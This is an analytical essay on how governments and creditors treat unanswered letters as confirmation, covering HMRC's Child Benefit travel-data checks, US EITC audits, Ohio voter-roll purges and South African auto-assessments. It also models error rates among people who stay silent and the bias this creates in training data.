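In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled on when people like Bauserman could sue. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) explains that the class could include only people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman filed his claim. Mendyk, whose tax refunds the agency began taking in 2014, would have been too late. In July 2022 the same court held by four votes to three that people could claim damages for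 violations of their due process rights under the state constitution. The state settled for $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

An appeals court let Cahoo's federal case proceed in 2019 on the allegation that the agency had cut off benefits without notice or a hearing. The trial judge later refused to let her sue on behalf of a class. In June 2023 the appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims against them. According to the opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits, and the agency sent them notices months or years before it took any money. The court found that no earlier case had clearly established that such a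 procedure was unlawful, and it did not decide whether it was. The claims against Fast Enterprises and CSG were still pending.

### Why travel data placed parents abroad

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families in the UK. A parent who moves abroad usually loses it but may have no reason to contact HMRC until the child turns 16, so wrong payments can continue for years. In 2021 HMRC began discussing a solution with the Home Office, the interior ministry, which holds international travel records. The two departments would look for claimants who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

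The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the government's spending watchdog, explains what was wrong with these records. They come mainly from details airlines send before departure, so they include people who booked and never flew. The UK does not collect border control data when people leave, and the system the Home Office used for sharing data had no border records of their return.

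HMRC also used only flight data at first. A family that flew to France and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned, as did people from Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border.

Sharna Vincent's family had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but could not go because of a serious illness. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports that she received a letter about the trip two years later. The airline's record of her booking was accurate, but HMRC needed to know where she lived in 2025.

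HMRC knew about most of these weaknesses. The Home Office had told it that the data could only be a starting point for further enquiries. Before writing to anyone in the pilot, experienced staff therefore checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which show whether a person has a job in the UK.

### Three versions of the check

HMRC has run the check in three forms.

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout | 2026 restart |
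| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel records | Flights in the previous 12 months | Flights in the previous five years | Flights, ferries and the Channel Tunnel |
| Employment check | Before the first letter | Not at the start; a simplified version from late October | Before the first letter |
| First form | 5 pages, 14 questions | 14 pages and 73 questions for European destinations; 18 questions for others | 6 pages, 15 questions |
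| Payments stop | As soon as the enquiry opens | As soon as the enquiry opens | After a month without a reply |
| No reply | HMRC ends the benefit | HMRC ends the benefit, after allowing four extra weeks | HMRC ends the benefit after a further month |

HMRC moved the employment check to the end of the process because of a staff shortage. The experienced compliance officers it had planned to use were not available in time, so it took on temporary staff, and it thought the check was too complicated for them. Operational staff agreed the change at a workshop in May 2025 without formally assessing the risks. HMRC chose the longer form because some people who move to Europe keep their entitlement under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and it wanted enough information to identify them. It did not test the form before sending the 73 questions to everyone who had travelled there.

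The change from 12 months to five years was an accident. HMRC discovered it only after the rollout had begun, because the Home Office was returning matches at about the same rate as before.

The rollout grew from a few hundred new enquiries a week in August 2025 to more than 5,000 a week in late October. HMRC then stopped opening cases, apologised, reintroduced the employment check and let parents confirm by telephone, without documents, that they were still eligible. HMRC restarted in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. Parents can now send evidence online, and HMRC sends the long form, as a second letter, only to those who may qualify under the withdrawal agreement.

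### Why the rollout found fewer ineligible parents

The National Audit Office compared the results of the pilot and the rollout as they stood in April 2026.

| | Pilot | Rollout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the employment check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

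In the rollout, HMRC therefore confirmed 59 per cent as eligible or cleared them by checking their employment, but only after suspending their payments. In a summary of its report, the National Audit Office says that HMRC suspended payments to over 8,000 eligible claimants without warning. That figure seems to leave out the 5,327 people cleared by the employment check. In the pilot, HMRC had cleared people through this check before it stopped any payments.

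HMRC attributes the fall from 54 to 38 per cent to its decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. The National Audit Office thought this had probably lowered the standard of evidence. Some parents who had moved abroad may have kept their benefit by saying on the phone that they lived in Britain, which would make the rollout's figure too low. Or the pilot's figure may be too high because it included parents who lived in Britain but lost their benefit because they never managed to send the documents, while similar parents in the rollout could confirm by phone.

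Several other things had changed. Among cases HMRC decided without the employment check, about 51 per cent were ineligible in the rollout and 61 per cent in the pilot, so the larger number of people with British jobs seems to explain only part of the fall. This calculation is rough because HMRC could not completely separate people cleared by the check from those who had sent evidence, as Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) told parliament in *Child Benefit*. HMRC also says that the simplified check was less strict than the original and favoured the claimant.

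The longer travel period probably had an effect too. Someone who spent 2022 in Spain and came home in 2023 could appear in a five-year search but not in a 12-month one, and so could Vincent's cancelled holiday. In some cases the child had not been born when the parent was supposedly abroad. The similar rate of matches does not rule out that effect, because it does not show how many of those people still lived overseas.

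The Northern Ireland cases received a lot of attention, but excluding them would raise the share of ineligible people in the whole rollout by only about one percentage point. HMRC's chief executive reported in a letter to MPs in September 2026 that 744 of the 826 people investigated there were eligible (Marks, 2026).

### "Ineligible" includes people who did not reply

HMRC ended the benefit of parents who did not respond, but the National Audit Office's table does not separate them from parents HMRC had shown to be living abroad. Both groups presumably count as "ineligible". The pilot has the same problem. HMRC invited parents to telephone interviews but dropped the interviews because few people attended, so silence was probably common there too.

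Statements to parliament show roughly how large the silent group is. Tomlinson (2025), in *Child Benefit*, said that by the end of November HMRC had found 1,019 claims to be incorrect. Another 7,781 enquiries were still open because the customer had not yet provided evidence.

In January 2026 Marks told MPs that HMRC had found 1,109 people non-compliant and had 5,600 cases open. He said the people in the open cases had not responded to letters, phone calls or other contacts, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*).

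HMRC later found recording errors in these early figures, and Marks gave a corrected series in September. At the end of December, HMRC had found 1,000 people ineligible and had 10,000 cases open. By the end of February, it had found 9,600 ineligible and had 500 cases open, while the number confirmed as eligible had risen by 900. HMRC therefore found the claimant ineligible in about nine in ten of the cases it closed in those two months.

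Most people now in that category had probably never replied, or had replied without sending enough evidence. Nobody has published the exact split, and some of them may have told HMRC that they had moved.

The share of closed cases that were ineligible rose from 8 to 41 per cent over the same two months. In March, Marks told MPs that the corrected figures showed the exercise was more effective than earlier reports had suggested, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Correcting the records changed the totals, but the 8 per cent for December was already a corrected figure, so most of the later rise came from closing the open cases.

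Many of the silent parents probably had left. Someone who has moved to Canada may never see a letter sent to an old address in Leeds. A parent still in Britain would notice the missing money, which is £44.95 a week for two children at 2026–27 rates. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal HMRC document that justified immediate suspension partly as "prompting customers to contact us". Silence after the money stops is much better evidence that a parent has left than silence after a letter, and far better than Michigan's evidence of fraud.

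Some parents in Britain will still have stayed silent. A parent might give up on a form with 73 questions, or be too ill to complete it. Higher-income households may have to pay back some or all of their Child Benefit through the tax system, so they lose less by ignoring the letter.

The number of ineligible people fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as HMRC reconsidered cases and accepted new evidence. These corrections help only people who eventually respond. HMRC could learn more by tracing a random sample of those who don't respond through school or health records.

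By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries since the restart and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, which Marks presents as a sign that the checks still find many ineligible claims. But a case stays open for at least two months if the parent never replies, so the ineligible share could rise as HMRC closes unanswered cases, even if it gets no better at selecting people.

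### HMRC's defence

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC assumed about 9,500 claims were ineligible, or roughly £6,300 per claim. The estimate therefore depends on treating people who did not reply as ineligible. If one in ten of the 9,500 were entitled to the benefit, about £6 million of the savings would be money HMRC should have paid to families.

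HMRC also argues that the check was well targeted. In the pilot, it found the claimant ineligible in 61 per cent of the enquiries it opened, compared with 50 per cent for its other Child Benefit checks. The obvious alternative was to make every family regularly reconfirm its eligibility, which would have troubled millions of people to find a few thousand ineligible claimants. When the rollout went wrong, HMRC began to correct it within two to four weeks and backdated the payments it restored. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. It pointed out to the auditors that complaints and compensation had both stayed low, although people had to show financial loss or distress to qualify for compensation.

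HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, decided to open enquiries, suspend payments and end benefits. This is a real difference from the fully automated part of MiDAS, because HMRC's staff could grant extensions and interpret evidence, and the phone calls in October and November got thousands of people's money back. But when a parent sent nothing, the official had to decide from the travel record and the lack of a reply alone. The contractors in the *Cahoo* case made a similar argument, that agency employees had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases. The judge was not persuaded, because both employees and the software had to find fraud if a questionnaire went unanswered.

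Marks now expects the whole programme to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government forecast in 2024. To limit the shortfall, HMRC is working with the Home Office on changes, including searching a longer period of travel records. It plans to exclude absences from before the parent was awarded the benefit, and to avoid investigating the same person twice for the same risk.

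## Who stays silent, and what silence says about accuracy

HMRC stopped Child Benefit for thousands of parents who had not answered its letters, and it has not published how many of them still lived in Britain. Some American programmes have better figures on how many people don't reply, but they rarely find out whether those people had good grounds to object.

### Tax credit audits by post

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) tops up low wages through the US tax system, mostly for workers with children. If a claim looks risky, the IRS holds back the refund and writes to the claimant for evidence, such as school records showing that the child lives at the claimant's address. The claimant has 30 days to reply to the first letter. If no reply comes, the IRS writes again, and after about six months of silence it refuses the whole credit.

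*The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) used IRS files to count the outcomes of nearly 1.3 million of these audits. The figures below combine the paper's results for wage earners and self-employed people.

| How the audit ended | Share of audits |
| --- | --- |
| The letter came back undelivered; credit refused | 12% |
| The claimant never replied; credit refused | 45% |
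| The claimant replied but did not answer the proposed refusal | 21% |
| The claimant signed to accept the refusal | 14% |
| The IRS allowed the credit in full | 7% |
| Other outcomes | Under 1% |

In 57 per cent of the audits, the IRS refused the credit without hearing from the claimant. Another 21 per cent of claimants sent something, but not enough, and then ignored a form asking them to accept the refusal. The study describes these people as passively agreeing with the decision but names the category "passive disagreement". Claimants face no penalty for leaving the form unsigned, so either description could be right.

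The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, reports a lower non-response rate for the 2019 fiscal year in *Low-Income Taxpayers Encounter Communication Barriers That Hinder Correspondence Audit Resolution*. The IRS closed 35 per cent of its mail audits of people with incomes below $50,000 without a reply. In about 14 per cent of those cases, the first letter had come back undelivered. The two counts cover different years, and the later one includes people who had not claimed the credit.

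People with questions had trouble reaching the IRS. Its letters gave no named contact, and it answered only about 392,000 of the 1.1 million calls to its main mail audit line that year. Although 55 per cent of the low-income people under audit had paid a professional to prepare their return, only 3 per cent had professional help with the audit. If the taxpayer did not reply, software could take the case from the first letter to closure without an examiner.

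### Health insurance and debt claims

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, removed few members during the pandemic. Enrolment in Medicaid and a related children's programme grew from 71 million in February 2020 to 94 million in March 2023, according to *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance*, a report by the federal auditor GAO. The states then rechecked everyone's eligibility. *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that over 56 million people kept their cover and over 25 million, or 31 per cent of those checked, lost it.

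Most of these people lost their cover for "procedural" reasons, such as not returning a form, so the state never established that they were ineligible. Fortune (2024) reported KFF's estimate that 70 per cent of the removals were procedural, while the government had predicted that nearly half would be. KFF points out that the percentage depends heavily on the base. If the share stayed at 70 per cent until the checks ended, procedural removals would be about 22 per cent of everyone the states checked.

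A later study, summarised by the HMP Global Learning Network, found that in the first year the states removed between 8.3 and 55.3 per cent of the people enrolled beforehand, with a median of 26.6 per cent. Differences in eligibility are unlikely to explain such a wide range, and the summary attributes it to the states' procedures and renewal policies. The median net fall in enrolment was smaller, at 13.9 per cent, because other people joined or came back. That figure doesn't show how many of the removed people returned, but the fact that some did is a reason not to treat an unreturned form as proof of ineligibility.

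Private creditors also benefit from silence. If someone in the US does not respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, an uncontested order to pay. CBS News reports that courts usually grant these requests without checking whether the debt is valid. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data* (2022), up to 82 per cent of debt suits end in default judgments. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) reports up to 4.7 million suits in 2022 and a sharp rise in filings over the next two years.

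If the court checks nothing, it enters the same judgment for a real debt as for one the defendant paid years ago. A creditor could therefore claim an 82 per cent success rate even if some of those debts had already been paid.

### Ohio's unanswered cards

In *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute* (2018), U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed about what a missing reply proves. Ohio thought that people who had not voted for two years might have moved, so it sent them a prepaid card asking them to confirm their address. Those who neither returned the card nor voted in the next four years lost their registration.

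According to Justice Breyer, Ohio sent cards to about 1.5 million people in 2012, nearly a fifth of its registered voters. About 60,000 replied that they had moved, 235,000 replied that they had not, and more than a million did not reply. About four out of five people who answered said the state was wrong to suspect they had moved.

Breyer, who dissented, wrote that a missing reply "essentially proves nothing at all". He noted that only about 4 per cent of Americans move to another county each year, but about 13 per cent of Ohio's voters had not replied. He thought that fewer than half of them could have moved.

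This comparison is a little unfair to Ohio, because these people had not voted for two years. At 4 per cent a year, about 640,000 of the state's 8 million voters would have changed county in that time. If nearly all of them stayed silent, they would make up roughly half of the silent group. Breyer's figures therefore support the weaker conclusion that a large share of the silent people had probably stayed where they were.

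Justice Alito, writing for the five-justice majority, called an unreturned card "some evidence" of a move, though not conclusive proof. The card was prepaid, he noted, and it warned people that they might lose their registration. In his view, Congress had judged that a reasonable person who wanted to vote would probably not ignore it, and the Court had no authority to overrule that judgment. The majority upheld Ohio's procedure without deciding how often the inference was right.

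Under the procedure, voting once in the next four years has the same effect as returning the card. This is a useful safeguard, because people who threw the card away could keep their registration by doing something they might have done anyway. Ruth Keller had no such safeguard, since the benefits office would not have learned where her son lived from anything in her ordinary life.

In Wisconsin, researchers could observe some of the mistakes. Officials used special poll books to list possible movers who had not answered a postcard, so that these people could still vote at their old address. Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021), in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*, found that at least 4 per cent of those listed voted at their old address, and that minority registrants were twice as likely as white registrants to do so.

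The 4 per cent is a minimum, because it leaves out anyone who had stayed at the address but did not vote. If half of those who had stayed voted, the real share would be 8 per cent. Even 8 per cent is far below what Breyer's figures suggest for Ohio. Wisconsin looked for movers in administrative records, which are probably better evidence of a move than not voting.

### Why people do not reply

*Nonresponse Error in Mail Surveys* uses survey researchers' standard division of unanswered mail into "noncontacts", where the letter never reaches the person, and "refusals", where it may have arrived but no answer comes back. It lists unclear instructions and an overly long form among the reasons for refusal. A person who cannot follow a form has not refused anything, so the word would be misleading if an authority used it in the same way.

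For an estimate, the important question is whether a cause silences mainly people whose estimate is correct or mainly people whose estimate is wrong.

| Cause of silence | Whom it mainly silences |
| --- | --- |
| The letter does not arrive | Depends on the estimate: often people with correct ones if the authority thinks they have moved away |
| The person does not understand it | Probably both groups |
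| Proof is too hard to get | People with wrong estimates |
| Fear of the authority | Probably both groups |
| Agreement | Mostly people with correct estimates |

The undelivered audit letters belong in the first row. A returned letter from the IRS is poor evidence that a child does not live with the claimant, but an unanswered card from Ohio may be decent evidence that the voter has left. Some people learn of a claim only when it takes effect. The Indiana Lawyer's *As more creditors go to court, defaults increase* reports that many people sued for debt said they first heard of the case when they got notice that the creditor was taking part of their wages.

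People often misunderstand the letter even when it arrives. Guyton and colleagues cite earlier reports that many people audited by mail may not know that they are being audited or what documents the IRS wants. The official guide to the credit is 38 pages long. The Taxpayer Advocate Service says that low-income taxpayers are more likely to have trouble reading or to speak limited English.

Proof is hardest to provide for people with complicated lives. A married couple with one child can send a birth certificate and a school letter. A grandmother who shares the care of a child with her unmarried daughter has to work out which of them may claim and then prove where the child slept. A cleaner paid in cash, with no bank account, may have no record of what she earned. Only people who want to dispute the refusal need these documents, so the difficulty of getting them mainly keeps people who were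 wrongly flagged from replying.

The same is true of the effort needed to defend a lawsuit. In many US states, defendants must file a formal written answer by a tight deadline, according to The Journalist's Resource. *Junk Justice*, Holland's study of 4,400 suits by companies that buy old debts, found that 98 per cent of the consumers had no lawyer. Those who said they would defend themselves also did badly, in court and in settlements. A defendant who expects to do badly may sensibly decide not to lose a day's pay to contest the suit, even if the debt is not theirs.

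Fear is harder to measure. Some people find an audit intimidating, and others may worry that a reply will draw attention to something else, such as undeclared cash work. They can have that worry whether or not the estimate is correct.

Some people stay silent because they agree. In the EITC audits, 14 per cent of claimants signed to accept the refusal even though they had nothing to gain by signing, and others who agreed presumably didn't bother to sign.

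### Simpler letters and reminders

If confusion or forgetfulness keeps people silent, a better letter should get more replies. Day Manoli and Saurabh Bhargava tested this in an IRS experiment published in 2015. The IRS sent a second mailing to 35,050 people who appeared entitled to the EITC but had not claimed it after a first notice. The reminder alone increased claims, and a simpler letter and a clearer statement of the money available each increased them further. Attempts to reduce stigma or to ease worries about the effort of claiming and the risk of an audit did not increase claims further.

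The gains from a reminder can be small. In *Results from a 2020 field experiment encouraging voting by mail*, postcards sent to a randomly chosen group of registered voters raised the share who applied for a postal ballot by 0.5 percentage points. A reminder with that effect would have brought only about 5,000 more replies from Ohio's million silent voters.

Neither experiment tested a letter that people had to dispute. People can claim a credit or ask for a ballot by filling in a form, but disputing an estimate often requires evidence as well. A reminder would help Tom Hale, the tiler, if he had forgotten about receipts in a drawer, but not if he had lost them.

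### The error rate among silent people

High non-response does not by itself make an estimate unreliable. What matters is whether people with wrong estimates reply more often than people with correct ones. Let *c* be the share of estimates that are correct. Let *s* be the chance that a person stays silent when the estimate is correct, and *w* the chance that a person stays silent when it is wrong. A share *cs* of all notices are then correct and unanswered, and a share (1 − *c*)*w* are wrong and unanswered. This gives:

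share of unanswered estimates that are wrong = (1 − *c*)*w* ÷ (*cs* + (1 − *c*)*w*)

Suppose an office sends 1,000 notices, of which 600 contain correct estimates (*c* = 0.6). Eighty per cent of people with correct estimates stay silent (*s* = 0.8), as do 50 per cent of people with wrong ones (*w* = 0.5).

- Correct and silent: 600 × 0.8 = 480
- Wrong and silent: 400 × 0.5 = 200
- All silent: 680
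- Share of silent people with wrong estimates: 200 ÷ 680 = 29 per cent

Silence is some evidence in the office's favour here, because the error rate among people who stayed silent is 29 per cent, lower than the 40 per cent among all 1,000 notices. But 200 of the people who stayed silent still pay money they do not owe.

The office's own records will look much better than this. If it handles every reply correctly, it cancels 200 estimates and confirms 120. If it also counts all 680 unanswered estimates as confirmed, it records 800 of 1,000 estimates as correct and reports 80 per cent accuracy, although the true figure is 60 per cent.

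The next table keeps the estimates the same and changes only how often people with wrong ones stay silent.

| Silence when the estimate is wrong (*w*) | Silent people | Of these, wrong | Error rate among the silent | Accuracy the office records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 560 | 80 | 14% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 680 | 200 | 29% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 800 | 320 | 40% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 860 | 380 | 44% | 98% |

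At *w* = 0.8, people are equally likely to stay silent whether the estimate is right or wrong, so silence carries no information, and the error rate among the silent is 40 per cent, the same as in the whole batch. If *w* is higher, silence is evidence that the estimate is wrong. This could happen if objecting requires old payslips while agreeing takes one click.

The last column can mislead a manager who relies on it. An office that makes objecting harder, for example by lengthening the form or leaving the phone number off the letter, will appear more accurate. In the table, its recorded accuracy rises from 80 to 92 per cent as the number of people who stay silent about a wrongful hit grows from 200 to 320.

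In practice the office does not know *c*, *s* or *w*. After 1,000 notices it knows that 120 estimates were correct and 200 were wrong, but it has not checked the other 680. The true accuracy could be as low as 12 per cent, if every silent person had a wrong estimate, or as high as 80 per cent, if none did.

The real cases leave similar uncertainty. If we take the Ohio replies at face value, between 4 and 84 per cent of the people who got a card had moved. Breyer and Alito could both be right about human nature and still be unable to tell from the cards how many had moved. In the EITC audits, the share of claims that deserved refusal could be as low as 14 per cent, if only the people who signed were ineligible, or as high as about 93 per cent, if everyone whose claim the IRS refused in full was ineligible.

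### Training a model on unanswered letters

An authority that uses a statistical model to choose whom to write to will usually retrain it on past cases. Each case needs a label showing whether the estimate was right. Staff know this if the person sent proof, but if the person stayed silent, the file contains only the estimate and a note that the case is closed.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions or behaviour determine which outcomes anyone can observe. The usual example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that person. An office that counts silence as confirmation makes a further mistake by filling in the missing labels with its own earlier estimates. It would record in its training data, as fact, that Ruth Keller's son lived with her.

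The damage is worst if some groups find it harder to reply than others. Suppose the benefits office sends 1,000 notices to tenants who have lived in the same place for years and 1,000 to tenants who move often. In both groups, 60 per cent of the estimates are correct, and 80 per cent of the people with correct estimates stay silent. But when the estimate is wrong, 20 per cent of the settled tenants stay silent, compared with 80 per cent of the frequent movers, because the movers miss letters and lose papers.

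| | Settled tenants | Frequent movers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong estimates | 400 | 400 |
| Successful objections | 320 | 80 |
| Accuracy the office records | 68% | 92% |
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% |

A model trained on these records will learn that moving often is a sign of a correct estimate. If the office follows it and shifts 500 notices from settled tenants to frequent movers, its recorded accuracy over all 2,000 notices rises from 80 to 86 per cent, while its true accuracy stays at 60 per cent. The number of people who stay silent about a wrong bill rises from 400 to 520, and their files go into the next round of training as correct estimates.

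Leaving the unanswered cases out of the training data does not solve this. Among the people who replied, the estimate was correct for 27 per cent of the settled tenants and 60 per cent of the frequent movers. The model would still direct notices to the movers, this time because most settled tenants who reply do so to correct a wrong estimate.

### Checking a random sample

The office can correct its figures by investigating some of the silent cases itself. It picks 100 of the 680 at random and finds out who lives in each home by phoning, visiting or asking the landlord. It should find about 29 wrong estimates, which suggests about 200 among all 680. Adding the 200 successful objections gives about 400 wrong estimates in 1,000, so the correct accuracy figure is about 60 per cent.

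A sample of 100 is small, so chance alone could easily produce anything from 20 to 38 wrong estimates. The office would then put its accuracy between about 54 and 66 per cent, which is imprecise but enough to rule out 80 per cent.

The same cases give the model better training data. Each checked case stands for 6.8 silent ones, so it should count 6.8 times in training, and the unchecked cases should not count. In the example with two groups of tenants, the office would need to sample both groups, or it could miss the difference between them.

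Staff must not pick the cases from people who complain late, because those people differ from the ones who never complain. They also must not run the check by sending another letter, because some people would not answer that one either. If investigators cannot establish the facts in 15 of the 100 cases, the office should report those 15 as unknown and give the result as a range.

The IRS already runs random audits for a different purpose. According to Guyton and colleagues, it carried out about 15,000 a year between 2008 and 2016, often with phone calls or meetings in which an auditor and the taxpayer worked out the correct tax together. These audits can show how common errors are among taxpayers in general, but not how many of the people who did not answer an EITC letter were entitled to the money, because the IRS chose those people for their high risk. To learn that, it would have to take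 a random sample of the unanswered mail audits and work through them with the taxpayers in the same way.

Checking a small sample of silent claimants in the field would take little extra staff time. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reports that a mail audit of a low-income taxpayer took an average of two hours of staff time in 2019, compared with 41 hours for a field audit. Field audits of 100 silent claimants would therefore take about 4,100 hours. That is less than 1 per cent of the roughly 640,000 hours needed, at two hours each, for the nearly 320,000 mail audits that the responsible division opened that year. The IRS has less staff time now because it lost 27 per cent of its workforce during 2025, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's report of January 2026. This loss is a reason to keep the sample small, but a smaller workforce is also likely to rely more on automatic closures.

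### When silence does mean agreement

Authorities can reasonably reply that most silent people have nothing to dispute. This is true of 480 out of 680 in the worked example, and it may well be true of the EITC audits too. An IRS study cited by Guyton and colleagues estimated that 43 to 50 per cent of all EITC claimants had claimed too much. The mail audits concentrate on the riskiest claims, so it would be surprising if most of those were sound. But someone who claimed too much may still be entitled to part of the credit, and the IRS refuses all of it when a claimant does not reply.

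Guyton and colleagues compared audited claimants with others who had similar risk scores but whom the IRS, partly by chance, did not audit. A year later, about 65 per cent of the unaudited group claimed the credit again, and the share among audited people was about 30 percentage points lower. This difference may not show that the audited people were ineligible, though an official could take it as a late admission that they had known they were ineligible all along.

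But people whose letters came back undelivered stopped claiming almost as often as people who received one and didn't reply. Among wage earners, claiming fell by 28 percentage points in the first group and 31 in the second. People who never got the letter cannot have been responding to its questions. Losing the refund may have been enough to put them off, and anyone who wanted to claim again had to file an extra form. Among wage earners who signed to accept the refusal, claiming fell by 40 points, which suggests that the silent group included some people who were less sure than the signers that they had been wrong.

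After an audit, another taxpayer was 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to claim the same child, which is also mixed evidence. Some of the first claimants may have had no right to the credit, but in other families a relative may have taken over a valid claim.

A randomised reminder would give better evidence. Suppose the office sends a second, simpler notice to half of its 680 silent people, chosen at random. If nearly everyone agrees with the estimate, few will reply and almost none will prove it wrong. If 30 of the 340 send in proof that clears them, and hardly anyone in the other half does, about 9 per cent of the people reminded had stayed silent even though the estimate was wrong. That figure is a minimum, because a reminder cannot help people who lack proof or have moved.

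Checks of a random sample are more conclusive, because they show whether *w* is lower than *s*. Michigan came close to such a test when it reviewed fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70 per cent of them. In laboratory experiments with pre-filled tax returns, researchers can measure *w* and *s* directly because they know the right figure in advance.

Agreement is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Many Robodebt recipients agreed with their annual pay figure because it was correct, and were still billed for a debt they did not owe. Someone may also accept a wrong estimate because they trust the authority to have calculated it properly. Counting such errors requires checking the underlying facts. Courts could do this for debt claims without hiring investigators by requiring creditors to produce the contract and payment history in a random sample of undefended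 suits.

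## When doing nothing counts as agreement: completed tax assessments

Every July the South African Revenue Service (SARS) works out the income tax of millions of people who have not filed a return, and tells each of them by text message or email when the result is ready. Taxpayers who agree with the figures don't have to do anything, and those due a refund normally get it within 72 hours. This auto-assessment saves honest taxpayers from filling in a form, without SARS accusing anyone of wrongdoing. It is probably the best way for an authority to treat silence as agreement, though a taxpayer who never checks the figures can still lose money.

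### How SARS completes an assessment

According to SARS's *How does Auto-Assessment work* (2026), the data come from employers, banks, medical schemes, retirement funds and other institutions. SARS uses these data to fill in the person's return and calculate the tax. If satisfied with the result, it issues the assessment on its website or app. The outcome is a refund, a payment due, or zero, according to SARS's *Check your Auto Assessment status and wait for the notice* (2026). People who have received no message by 12 July have to file a return themselves.

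The employer's figure is an annual total, like the one Centrelink divided by 26 in the Robodebt scheme. SARS doesn't need to divide it, because South Africa taxes people on their income for the whole year. SARS also doesn't complete assessments for people it knows too little about, such as landlords and anyone whose personal details are incomplete.

At first, SARS was worse at choosing whom to auto-assess. The accountants' body SAICA (2020) reported that third parties had supplied faulty data and that SARS had issued auto-assessments to people who had other income to declare or travel costs to claim. In 2021, taxpayers still had to accept the completed return before SARS assessed them. Creamer Media's *The SARS auto-assessment process* (2022) reports that SARS now issues the assessment first, so a person who does nothing ends up with a tax assessment instead of an unfiled return.

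A taxpayer who disagrees files a return online and can easily add missing income or deductions, such as a donation. But she cannot change what an institution has reported. If her medical scheme gave SARS the wrong amount, she has to ask the scheme to correct it, wait for the new figure to reach SARS, and then file. This is slow if the institution, such as a former employer, doesn't answer emails.

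### When the assessment becomes final

SARS issues auto-assessments under section 95 of South Africa's Tax Administration Act, which allows it to estimate the tax of someone who has not submitted a return (Acts Online, *Tax Administration Act, 2011*, 2011). The law has no separate category for auto-assessments, so they are legally default assessments, even though SARS issues them before the taxpayer has missed any deadline.

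The taxpayer can send in a full return and ask for a change within 40 business days of the date of the assessment, or by a later date if the Commissioner announces one. If SARS refuses, she can object, and the time for objecting runs from the refusal. If SARS receives no return, the assessment is final under section 100 of the Act.

For an assessment dated 1 July 2026, the 40 business days would have ended on 27 August. SARS's *Extension of Date to Request a Reduced or Additional Assessment* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 October for everyone assessed by 27 August. People assessed later keep the ordinary 40 business days, which end after 23 October. These extensions have become routine. SARS's 2024 notice set the deadline at 21 October, and its 2025 notice set it at 20 October.

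Someone with reasonable grounds for being late can ask a senior official for more time. The Act caps the extension at 40 business days or the period in section 99, whichever is longer. A 2016 edition from the legal publisher Juta gives the section 99 period as three years for an original assessment by SARS. Ruth Keller, away nursing her father, would have a good case for an extension but would probably not need one, because a 16-week response window would still be open when she got home. Tax Consulting's *SARS extends auto assessment correction deadline* (2026) warns that missing the deadline can turn a simple correction into a formal dispute.

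The deadline limits the taxpayer more than it limits SARS. Under section 100, SARS can still make an additional assessment within the Act's time limits, so it can pursue undeclared income after the taxpayer has lost the ordinary right to claim a missing deduction.

Some people are also not allowed to stay silent. Under SARS's *Returns to Be Submitted by a Person* (2026), auto-assessment excuses a person from filing only if SARS's records of income, exemptions, deductions and rebates are complete and correct. A nurse who has rented out a room still has to file if SARS has no record of the rent. Read literally, the rule also requires a return from a taxpayer whose only problem is a missed deduction, even though the mistake raises her own tax. Late returns can bring a penalty of 250 to 16,000 rand a month, depending on income, according to ITWeb's *SARS's expanded auto assessments pay off* (2026).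 SARS may therefore treat a person's silence as agreement in July and then as a failure to file the following year.

### The 2026 season

In June SARS (2026) forecast that it would issue about 6 million auto-assessments between 1 and 12 July. On 2 July SARS (2026) announced that it had issued more than 1.9 million by the end of the first day. ITWeb reported a total of over 6.9 million by 30 September, 20 per cent more than the year before. Comparing that total with the forecast does not show how accurate the forecast was, because it covered only the first 12 days.

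Some of the new recipients were provisional taxpayers, who pay tax in advance, usually because they have income besides a salary. SARS's web page *Changes for Filing Season 2026* (2026) gives them until 22 January 2027 to correct an auto-assessment, but the official notice from June sets a deadline of 23 October and makes no exception for them. A provisional taxpayer who waits until January will have missed the deadline in the notice.

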